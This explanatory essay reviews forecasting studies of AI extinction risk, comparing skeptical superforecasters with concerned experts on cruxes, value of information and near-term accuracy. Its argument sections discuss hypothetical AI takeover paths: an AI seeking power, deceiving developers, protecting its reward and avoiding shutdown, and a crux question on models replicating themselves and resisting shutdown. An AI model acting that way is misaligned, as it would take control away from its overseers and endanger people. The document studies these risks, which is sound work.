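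Relations between the groups were mostly good. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not. Some people on both sides still felt the others had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

The institute calls its evidence against Alexander's explanation "moderate," which seems about right. Its own staff judged how well the accounts matched, and a person can summarize an argument correctly without understanding why others find it convincing. A harder test would have been to mix a group's own statements with its opponents' imitations and see whether its members could tell them apart. But the skeptics could clearly state the case for AI risk, so it is unlikely that they gave low estimates because they had never heard it.

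### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable by 2100. The skeptics' median probability that "powerful AI" would exist by then was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The question defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of American economists.

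The institute asked both groups when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never."

The skeptics expected powerful AI within 77 years but did not expect it to take over for another three and a half centuries. They gave several reasons for the delay. The last 5% of tasks might include some of the most important ones, much as self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before they could handle everything. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control over physical resources. Two skeptics thought that systems trained mainly on text would run short of useful data, and said they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory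 experience as people do.

The median skeptic also gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it would not be widely used, because it was too expensive or because societies chose to hold it back. The concerned group put this at 4%. The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest answer among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

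The groups were much closer over a longer period and with a broader definition of harm. At one participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including human extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population caused by AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a severe outcome first occurs | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
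|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But medians for separate questions need not add up to 100%, and the skeptics' medians add up to almost 110%. Adding the first three rows instead gives the skeptics a total risk of about 40% too. The two groups do agree, but the figures are too rough to show exactly how closely.

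80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an article based on the institute's work, highlighted the finding that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This is true if "catastrophe" is defined broadly. A skeptic could arrive at 30% by imagining a world in which AI makes most people miserable but kills few of them. It was also easy for the two groups to agree about such a distant future, because nobody has a record of accuracy over a thousand years.

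In their forecasts for this century, the groups differed most on whether AI would cause human extinction without any human intending it. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. For extinction as an unintended side effect of an AI's actions, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The groups were closer on extinction through human misuse of AI, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics were more pessimistic about misuse causing a large fall in well-being, at 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

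Few of the skeptics were relaxed about the risk. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% or a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. For people who think like this, even a large ratio between two risk estimates may make little difference to what they want done.

### What a powerful AI would want

Most of the concerned group thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably develop goals that put people in danger. Their main reason was instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final goal. One tournament team had described an AI that disempowers people to protect its reward, and instrumental convergence extends the worry to other goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems or add money to a bank account will also do better if it has more resources and nobody switches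 it off.

The skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw no good reason to think it likely. They said an AI might have countless different goals, and only a few would be served by getting rid of people. They also argued that deception and violence take resources and carry risks, and that an AI trained on human writing would probably absorb some human values. One skeptic gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and guessed that some other skeptics would find that high. A skeptic could accept 15% and still give a very low overall estimate if they doubted that such an AI would exist by 2100 or could kill everyone if it did.

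The concerned group replied that a system might learn in training to imitate people in familiar situations without sharing their motives, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like it. The system might then behave quite differently in a new situation. They also argued that building some safe systems would not be enough, because someone would eventually give a highly capable AI an open-ended goal, and systems made safe by limiting what they can do might be too weak to stop it.

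One member of the concerned group, summarizing the skeptics' best arguments, replied that if AI improves gradually, there will be many systems of similar strength with different interests. Some would have good reason to keep a dangerous rival away from military computers, and perhaps to preserve the existing economic and political order. This would make extinction less likely, but only if no single system pulled far ahead. The concerned group thought one might, because an AI with human-level abilities could speed up AI research.

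Skeptics often pointed out that there was little direct evidence about AI extinction risk in 2023. Some said a real demonstration of dangerous AI behavior would influence them more than further theory.

### Slow change and the fate of other species

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people could keep living safely alongside machines smarter than themselves.

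The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes years to perfect, and then people take years to adopt it. One skeptic noted that old technologies often last longer than predicted because people are attached to them or because they remain useful. Reasoning from the past can also lead to a low estimate of extinction risk. Humanity has survived for perhaps 2,000 centuries, and a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in 2,000 trials gives about one in 2,000. That is roughly 0.05% per century, not far from the skeptics' median of 0.12%.

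The concerned group replied that such records are a poor guide to something new. None of those 2,000 centuries included a machine that could outthink people, so the record mostly shows that natural hazards rarely wipe out humanity. I find that reply convincing against the calculation but weaker against the observation about slow adoption, which comes from the history of technology itself. Rapid progress in AI systems would not settle the disagreement either, because the skeptics already expected powerful AI but doubted that it would quickly gain power over the physical world.

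The concerned group started from what has happened to other species. When humans spread across the world, large mammals disappeared from most continents, and this did not require any hostility toward the animals. The group argued that humanity's prospects look poor if AI becomes as far superior to people as people are to mammoths.

This comparison also has weaknesses. Many species have lived alongside humans without dying out, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often such species had gone extinct. People also choose how to build and train AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. The skeptics expected people to react once AI began to cause serious harm. The concerned group could answer that an AI might try to use far more of the Earth's surface than humans have so far, and that competing developers may not react in time.

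The concerned group's forecasts also suggest that they did not take the comparison literally. Their median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, so the typical member thought this at least 50% likely by then. Their median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. Even if every such catastrophe followed displacement, these figures would imply at most about a 40% chance of catastrophe if AI displaced humans. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but it fits with comments from some participants that a world run mainly by AI would not necessarily be bad.

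### Arguments with many steps

The skeptics' most common objection was that the route to extinction has too many steps. Someone has to build a superintelligent AI, it has to acquire dangerous goals, people have to fail to control it, and it has to kill everyone. The probability of all four happening is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it.

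If each of four steps is 20% likely, the chance of all four is 0.16%, close to the skeptics' final median. If each is 70% likely, the chance is 24%, close to where the concerned group began. So the two sides could end up 150 times apart while differing by a factor of only three and a half at each step, without either making a huge mistake anywhere. This may be one reason the debate rarely produced a single decisive point.

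A participant in the concerned group, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, pointed out that survival, rather than extinction, may be the outcome that requires many things to go right. For example, developers would have to solve alignment, every major company would have to use the solution, and governments would have to stop anyone who refused. If each of these is 90% likely given the ones before it, humanity has a 73% chance of surviving and a 27% chance of failing. Teshi called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure."

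Both ways of listing the steps are valid, and a consistent person should reach the same answer by either, but each has a typical error. People who multiply the probabilities of many steps toward disaster may leave out other routes to the same outcome, or forget that the steps are connected. An AI that has already outwitted its developers and several governments is more likely to succeed at whatever it tries next, so the later probabilities should be higher. People who list the conditions for survival can make the opposite mistake and treat a safeguard as essential when others could replace it.

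Some worried people deny that their argument is long. One concerned participant said roughly that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it will want. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a forum post, is similarly brief. It treats superintelligence as a matter of time and argues that any reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Shortening the argument did not end the dispute. A reader rejected the 1% estimate, replying that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular decade should start out very small. The 2023 skeptics could not have relied heavily on this reply, because they had already given powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, though they thought superintelligence would take longer.

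The skeptics' deeper objection was to relying on theory at all. One of them, called Blake in the report, cited a researcher's remark that in most fields people can check an argument by observation or mathematics, but that neither is available for AI risk. A member of the concerned group conceded that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong. Blake compared the worried scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. But programmers spent years repairing software beforehand, so the quiet outcome doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

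Theory has a poor record on such questions, but waiting for evidence is safe only if dangerous abilities become visible well before an AI could use them to do irreversible harm. The skeptics generally expected that much warning because they expected AI's power over the world to grow slowly.

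## 2023 to 2024: which future events would change each side's mind

The skeptics wanted evidence rather than theory, so researchers in the 2023 study also tried to establish what evidence would be enough. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known soon and might change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The institute turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Almost all would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

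A consistent person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to their estimate today. Anyone who expects to be more worried next year, on average, should already be more worried now. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### What an answer is worth to one person

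Value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. It depends on how likely the event is as well as how much it would change the estimate. The median skeptic said that two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question's value of information was close to zero for them.

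The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a person who changes a probability from *q* to *p*, the divergence is:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. As *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains, the divergence is how much someone who believes *p* expects to outscore someone who believes *q*. A change of the same size produces a larger divergence when the probability is near zero. For example, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% has about 100 times the divergence of a move from 15% to 15.1%.

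Value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*))

Here *U* is the ultimate outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and *C* is the crux event. P(*C*) is the person's probability that the crux event will happen, and P(not *C*) that it won't. P(*U*) is their current estimate of the probability of *U*. P(*U*|*C*) is their estimate if the crux event happens, and P(*U*|not *C*) if it doesn't. The published values match logarithms to base 10.

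Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for each side. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |
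| Value of information | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Share of the maximum | about 5% | about 9.5% |

Both pairs average back to the starting estimate, as they should. The concerned participant's crux would lower their estimate of the risk if it happened, while the skeptic's would raise theirs.

The last row shows each crux's value of information as a share of the maximum, which is the value of a perfect oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The skeptic is already nearly certain, so they would learn little even from the oracle. The skeptic's crux therefore has the lower value of information but the higher share of the maximum.

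The institute chose these numbers to match the typical participant's single most informative question, which captured 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These percentages are probably too high, because they use each person's best result from more than 30 rough forecasts, some of which will have come out high by chance. When everyone in a group had to use the same question, the best one resolving by 2030 captured a median of 2.43% for the concerned group and 1.15% for the skeptics.

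### What an answer would do to a disagreement

Two people can both learn a lot from an event and remain just as far apart. Value of discrimination (VOD) therefore measures how much an answer should narrow or widen the disagreement between them. If their estimates of catastrophe are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is the divergence taken in both directions:

*D* = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

Value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement to expect once the answer is known:

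VOD = *D*₀ − (*w* × *D*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *D*₂)

*D*₀ is the disagreement today, *D*₁ is the disagreement if the crux event happens, and *D*₂ is the disagreement if it does not. The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. The institute converts both probabilities to odds, takes the square root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability.

For example, Alice thinks AGI is 99% likely and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% whether or not it arrives. Bob thinks AGI is 1% likely and puts the risk at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, or about 1% overall. Their disagreement today is 1.28. It would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The compromise between their odds of AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, is a 50% chance, so the expected disagreement is a little under 0.8 and the value of discrimination is about 0.5.

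The value is positive for a convergent crux, which should bring the two people's views closer together, and negative for a divergent crux, which should push them further apart.

### The replication crux

The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Pairing each of the 11 skeptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gave 121 pairs. This question should narrow the disagreement most for 49 of them. The runner-up, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without being asked, came first for only seven.

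The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, a skeptic and a concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, estimate today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if there is none by the deadline | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

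The compromise probability of a positive finding is about 22%. With that weight, the pair's disagreement should shrink by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. The institute applies the same percentage to the 22.7-point gap, which reduces it to 21.5 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. Either way, resolving the best available question should narrow the gap by only about one point.

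A positive finding would drive Blake and Yael further apart. They would converge only if evaluators found nothing, because Yael would become less worried. The expected convergence also depends on the two disagreeing about how likely a positive finding is. At Yael's own estimate of 31.5%, the possible rise and fall in Yael's worry cancel out exactly. The compromise estimate of 22% gives less weight to the rise, so the expected gap shrinks.

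The group medians show a similar pattern. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Skeptics did not expect AI to have these abilities by 2030, so a real demonstration would give them evidence that theory had not. A negative result would match their expectations and leave their estimate at about 0.1%.

The median concerned participant gave a positive finding a 25% chance and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 22.8% without one. They expected these abilities to emerge, so several more years of progress without any sign of them would be mildly reassuring.

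A positive finding would make some concerned participants more worried, because dangerous AI would have come sooner, and one slightly less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch the problem. The concerned participants' median risk estimate after a positive finding was 25%, the same as before. One skeptic doubted that the finding would matter much, since a model might barely meet the criteria and people would probably strengthen their safeguards in response.

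An evaluator must find that leading models have all three abilities, either in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. An AI agent breaking out of a test environment, or obtaining computing power it was not given, would not be enough on its own. If evaluators disagree, a panel will try to establish what most of them believe.

As of December 2026, evaluators can answer the question yes at any time, but they can't answer no until the deadline at the end of 2030. Most of the expected convergence would come from the reassurance of a no, so it is not due until then, although each year without a positive finding should provide a little reassurance.

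### What each side was waiting for

Apart from the replication question, the events that would change the two groups' minds were mostly different. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if an event happens by 2030 and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Skeptics: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
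| Most people who have studied alignment carefully agree on a solution in principle | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
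| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

Alignment research mattered most to the concerned group. Both groups saw a 5% chance that experts would agree alignment had been solved in principle, but only the concerned group would change its estimate of extinction risk if that happened. The concerned group would choose the experts, which may help explain why the skeptics wouldn't change their estimate.

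The events that most interested the skeptics fit their reasons for doubt. One was progress in lethal technology, which would make it easier to kill everyone. They would also pay attention if developers had to disable a system that sought power, or if an AI deliberately swung an election.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one group's uncertainties would do little to persuade the other. This is broadly right but slightly understates the overlap. They rank questions by median value of information, which puts the replication question eighth for the skeptics, but it ranks second by share of the maximum.

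Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their own estimates at all if those researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would adjust their estimates slightly in response to a shift among superforecasters.

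The institute's preferred explanation is that participants expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their forecasts only if convincing new evidence had appeared, so the result need not mean that people follow their friends. But a question about the median forecast of a group of superforecasters doesn't help in deciding what evidence to look for. It is also partly circular for the skeptics, because most of them belonged to that group.

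The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, a concerned participant called Riley began with an estimate of 30% and a skeptic called Claire with 0.0000001%. Riley saw a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire saw a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. Because Claire's probability is so low, the compromise between the two is only about 5%, so the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried gets most of the weight. Their expected gap therefore grows from 30 points to about 33.

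### Events that would change little

Several developments that people often discuss as signs of danger would do little to change either side's mind. For the median person in each group, learning whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value for estimating AI risk. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI. Mandatory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI were equally uninformative.

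Greater ability alone would not persuade the skeptics either. They gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, and a 20% chance that it would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems. The concerned group gave the mathematical question only 10%. Neither achievement would move the median skeptic's estimate far from 0.1%, so rapid progress of this kind since 2023 gives little reason to expect that the skeptics have changed their minds.

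The question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 captured 8.93% of the maximum for the median concerned participant, more than any question that resolved by 2030. Across both groups, such explosive growth would make ten participants more worried and eight less worried, while four would not change. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

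All these figures depend on people predicting how they would react to events that have not happened, and there are signs that they did not do this very well. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI-caused disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study partly because governments and the public had begun to respond.

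The rankings are also uncertain. The institute repeatedly drew random groups of 11 from the existing answers, allowing the same person to appear more than once, to see whether the same questions still ranked highest. A few did, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely due to chance.

### The Conditional Trees study

The 2023 participants may have missed better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for some by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each of which changes the probability of the next and finally of AI extinction. In interviews of about an hour, interviewees estimated the probability of AI extinction by 2100 and then named events that would substantially change their estimate. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10%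 chance of happening and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

Staff wrote 75 forecasting questions from these interviews. Eight skeptical superforecasters, all from the 2023 study, spent about a minute on each answer. One of the eight lacked the official title but had a comparable record. The institute then chose a smaller set of questions for the superforecasters to consider for about 20 minutes each. It compared the results with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

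Among questions that resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .025). Among questions that resolved between 2040 and 2070, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .10).

The comparison favours the interview questions, because most of them had already passed a screening that relied partly on the same eight people. The questions from the sites had been chosen only for their popularity, and most of their writers weren't trying to find early signs of extinction.

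One superforecaster's answer also had a large effect on the result. The top-rated question for 2030 was about AI systems keeping many people from using their money, voting or moving freely. It captured 3.55% of the maximum on average, but 25% for this superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5%, and the interview questions' advantage on the 2030 set would shrink by about a third. The advantage would still be large, so interviews probably do produce better questions, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

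McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, whose average estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 16.8%. These experts found questions about 2050 and 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030 (5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63%). For the superforecasters, the difference was small. If the experts are right about how they would react, most of the evidence that could change their minds will arrive well after 2030.

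As in 2023, the experts cared more than the superforecasters about alignment. Their highest-rated question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. On average, the experts would become more worried if it did. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. The study had no relaxed experts or worried superforecasters to survey, so it cannot separate the effects of expertise or forecasting skill from the effects of people's existing opinions.

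The 2023 study had not tested what several surprises together would do. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four events:

- AI systems keep many people from using their money, voting or moving freely.
- Experts judge that pathogens able to cause human extinction will soon be feasible at low cost.
- AI kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectually.
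- Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power.

If all four events happened, the superforecasters' estimates would rise by an average factor of 10.7, which implies a risk of about 10%. That is still below the average expert's starting estimate of 16.8%.

The superforecasters' average starting estimate of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the 2024 survey. Two of the seven superforecasters raised their estimates substantially, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change theirs. Those two changes account for only half a percentage point of the rise. Some of the rest may come from the method, since the institute derived the later figure from averaged forecasts for the 16 combinations. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two forecasters may have reacted to recent events or to thinking through the scenarios.

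## 2025: how the 2022 short-term forecasts turned out

The 2023 and 2024 studies relied on people guessing how they would react to future events, but by mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions that the tournament asked in 2022 had resolved and could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

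### Nearly equal scores

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts who were forecasting in their own fields. According to its summary, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 57th. That difference could easily be due to chance.

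Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

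The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Good forecasters are hard to tell apart on such questions. Under a squared-error rule, for example, someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that never happens gets a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gives it 3% gets 0.0009. Surprising events affect scores much more, and the clearest surprises were in climate technology and AI.

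Climate technology advanced more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, which made them less accurate on these two climate questions but more accurate on AI.

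### The four AI questions

Three of the four AI questions were about how well language models would score on existing tests: MATH (competition problems for secondary-school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long reading passages). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

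| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

For the three tests, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. Using the achieved score as the threshold always favours whoever forecast higher, so it could hide an overestimate. Both groups' forecasts were too low here, since they gave every outcome less than a 50% chance, though the experts' were closer. The QuALITY result was only slightly above the middle of the range the experts expected. The superforecasters' worst miss on the tests was MMLU, where they gave the result about a one-in-14 chance.

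AI's gold medal result at the Olympiad surprised nearly everyone. In 2022, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025, almost four times the superforecasters' figure, but anyone relying on either forecast would have planned for it not to happen.

### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which helps explain why its participants underestimated AI progress. Many people who forecast in 2025 also underestimated further progress, even though they had seen three more years of it.

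In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the institute's standing panel. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined that panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers alongside everyone else's.

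Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters or the public. AI scored 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

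Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

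The timing of the comparison makes forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress somewhat more than they did. If AI passes a year-end forecast in April, Todd can immediately count that forecast as too low, but he can't count a forecast as too high until the end of December. He acknowledges that his own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 might turn out to be too high. But timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI came close to his 2030 figure more than three years early.

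Experts do not always forecast faster progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The surveyed researchers were a much broader group than the tournament's experts, and a randomly chosen AI researcher might not have done better than a superforecaster on the tournament's questions.

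### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped that the short-term scores would help settle whose long-term estimates to believe. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of risk by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of several long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

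A weak relationship could still exist. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 or larger to be distinguishable from chance, and many people dropped out. A score based on at most 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any true correlation look smaller. Most of those questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen, for example, might be a poor guide to someone's judgment about whether machines will turn against people.

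A more basic reason to expect no correlation is that the participants most worried about AI and those least worried made similar short-run forecasts, as Karger had found earlier. If two people predict the same thing for 2024, what happens in 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. The two groups disagree about what AI will do once it is much more capable, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

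A survey of a very different group had a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people whom AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate about developments in 2025 than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

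One explanation is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. A forecaster may expect AI to master every test within a few years and still think that machines able to replace all workers are decades away, because the tests leave out much of what workers do. Epoch AI cites two researchers, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose expected dates for such machines differ widely for this reason.

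On the tournament's short-term questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts in their own fields, and the most accurate participants were not noticeably less worried than the rest. Before these results, it was reasonable to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction over the experts' 3% because superforecasters had been more accurate elsewhere. The results don't show that 3% is correct, but anyone who prefers 0.38% now needs a reason other than the superforecasters' general record.

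### Whether the experts have earned more trust

The argument for giving the experts' estimate more weight is that the dispute is about AI, so the AI questions should count for more than those on hydrogen or nuclear weapons, and the experts were closer on all four AI questions. Todd's comparison found the same ordering among later forecasts. The superforecasters' error plausibly came from their tendency to start from past rates of change, which works well for most political questions but badly for a technology whose progress is speeding up.

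The ratios in the table show how strongly each result should have changed the mind of someone who, in 2022, thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. The four results were far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on all three tests and helped AI to win gold. If all four reflect a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive. The right figure is probably nearer to the lower range than to 65 to 1.

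The Olympiad question may also overstate how wrong forecasters were about AI in general. They were predicting when an event would happen, and a question of that kind can be scored in 2025 only if the event has already happened. Scores from 2025 therefore leave out questions about events that have been slow to arrive.

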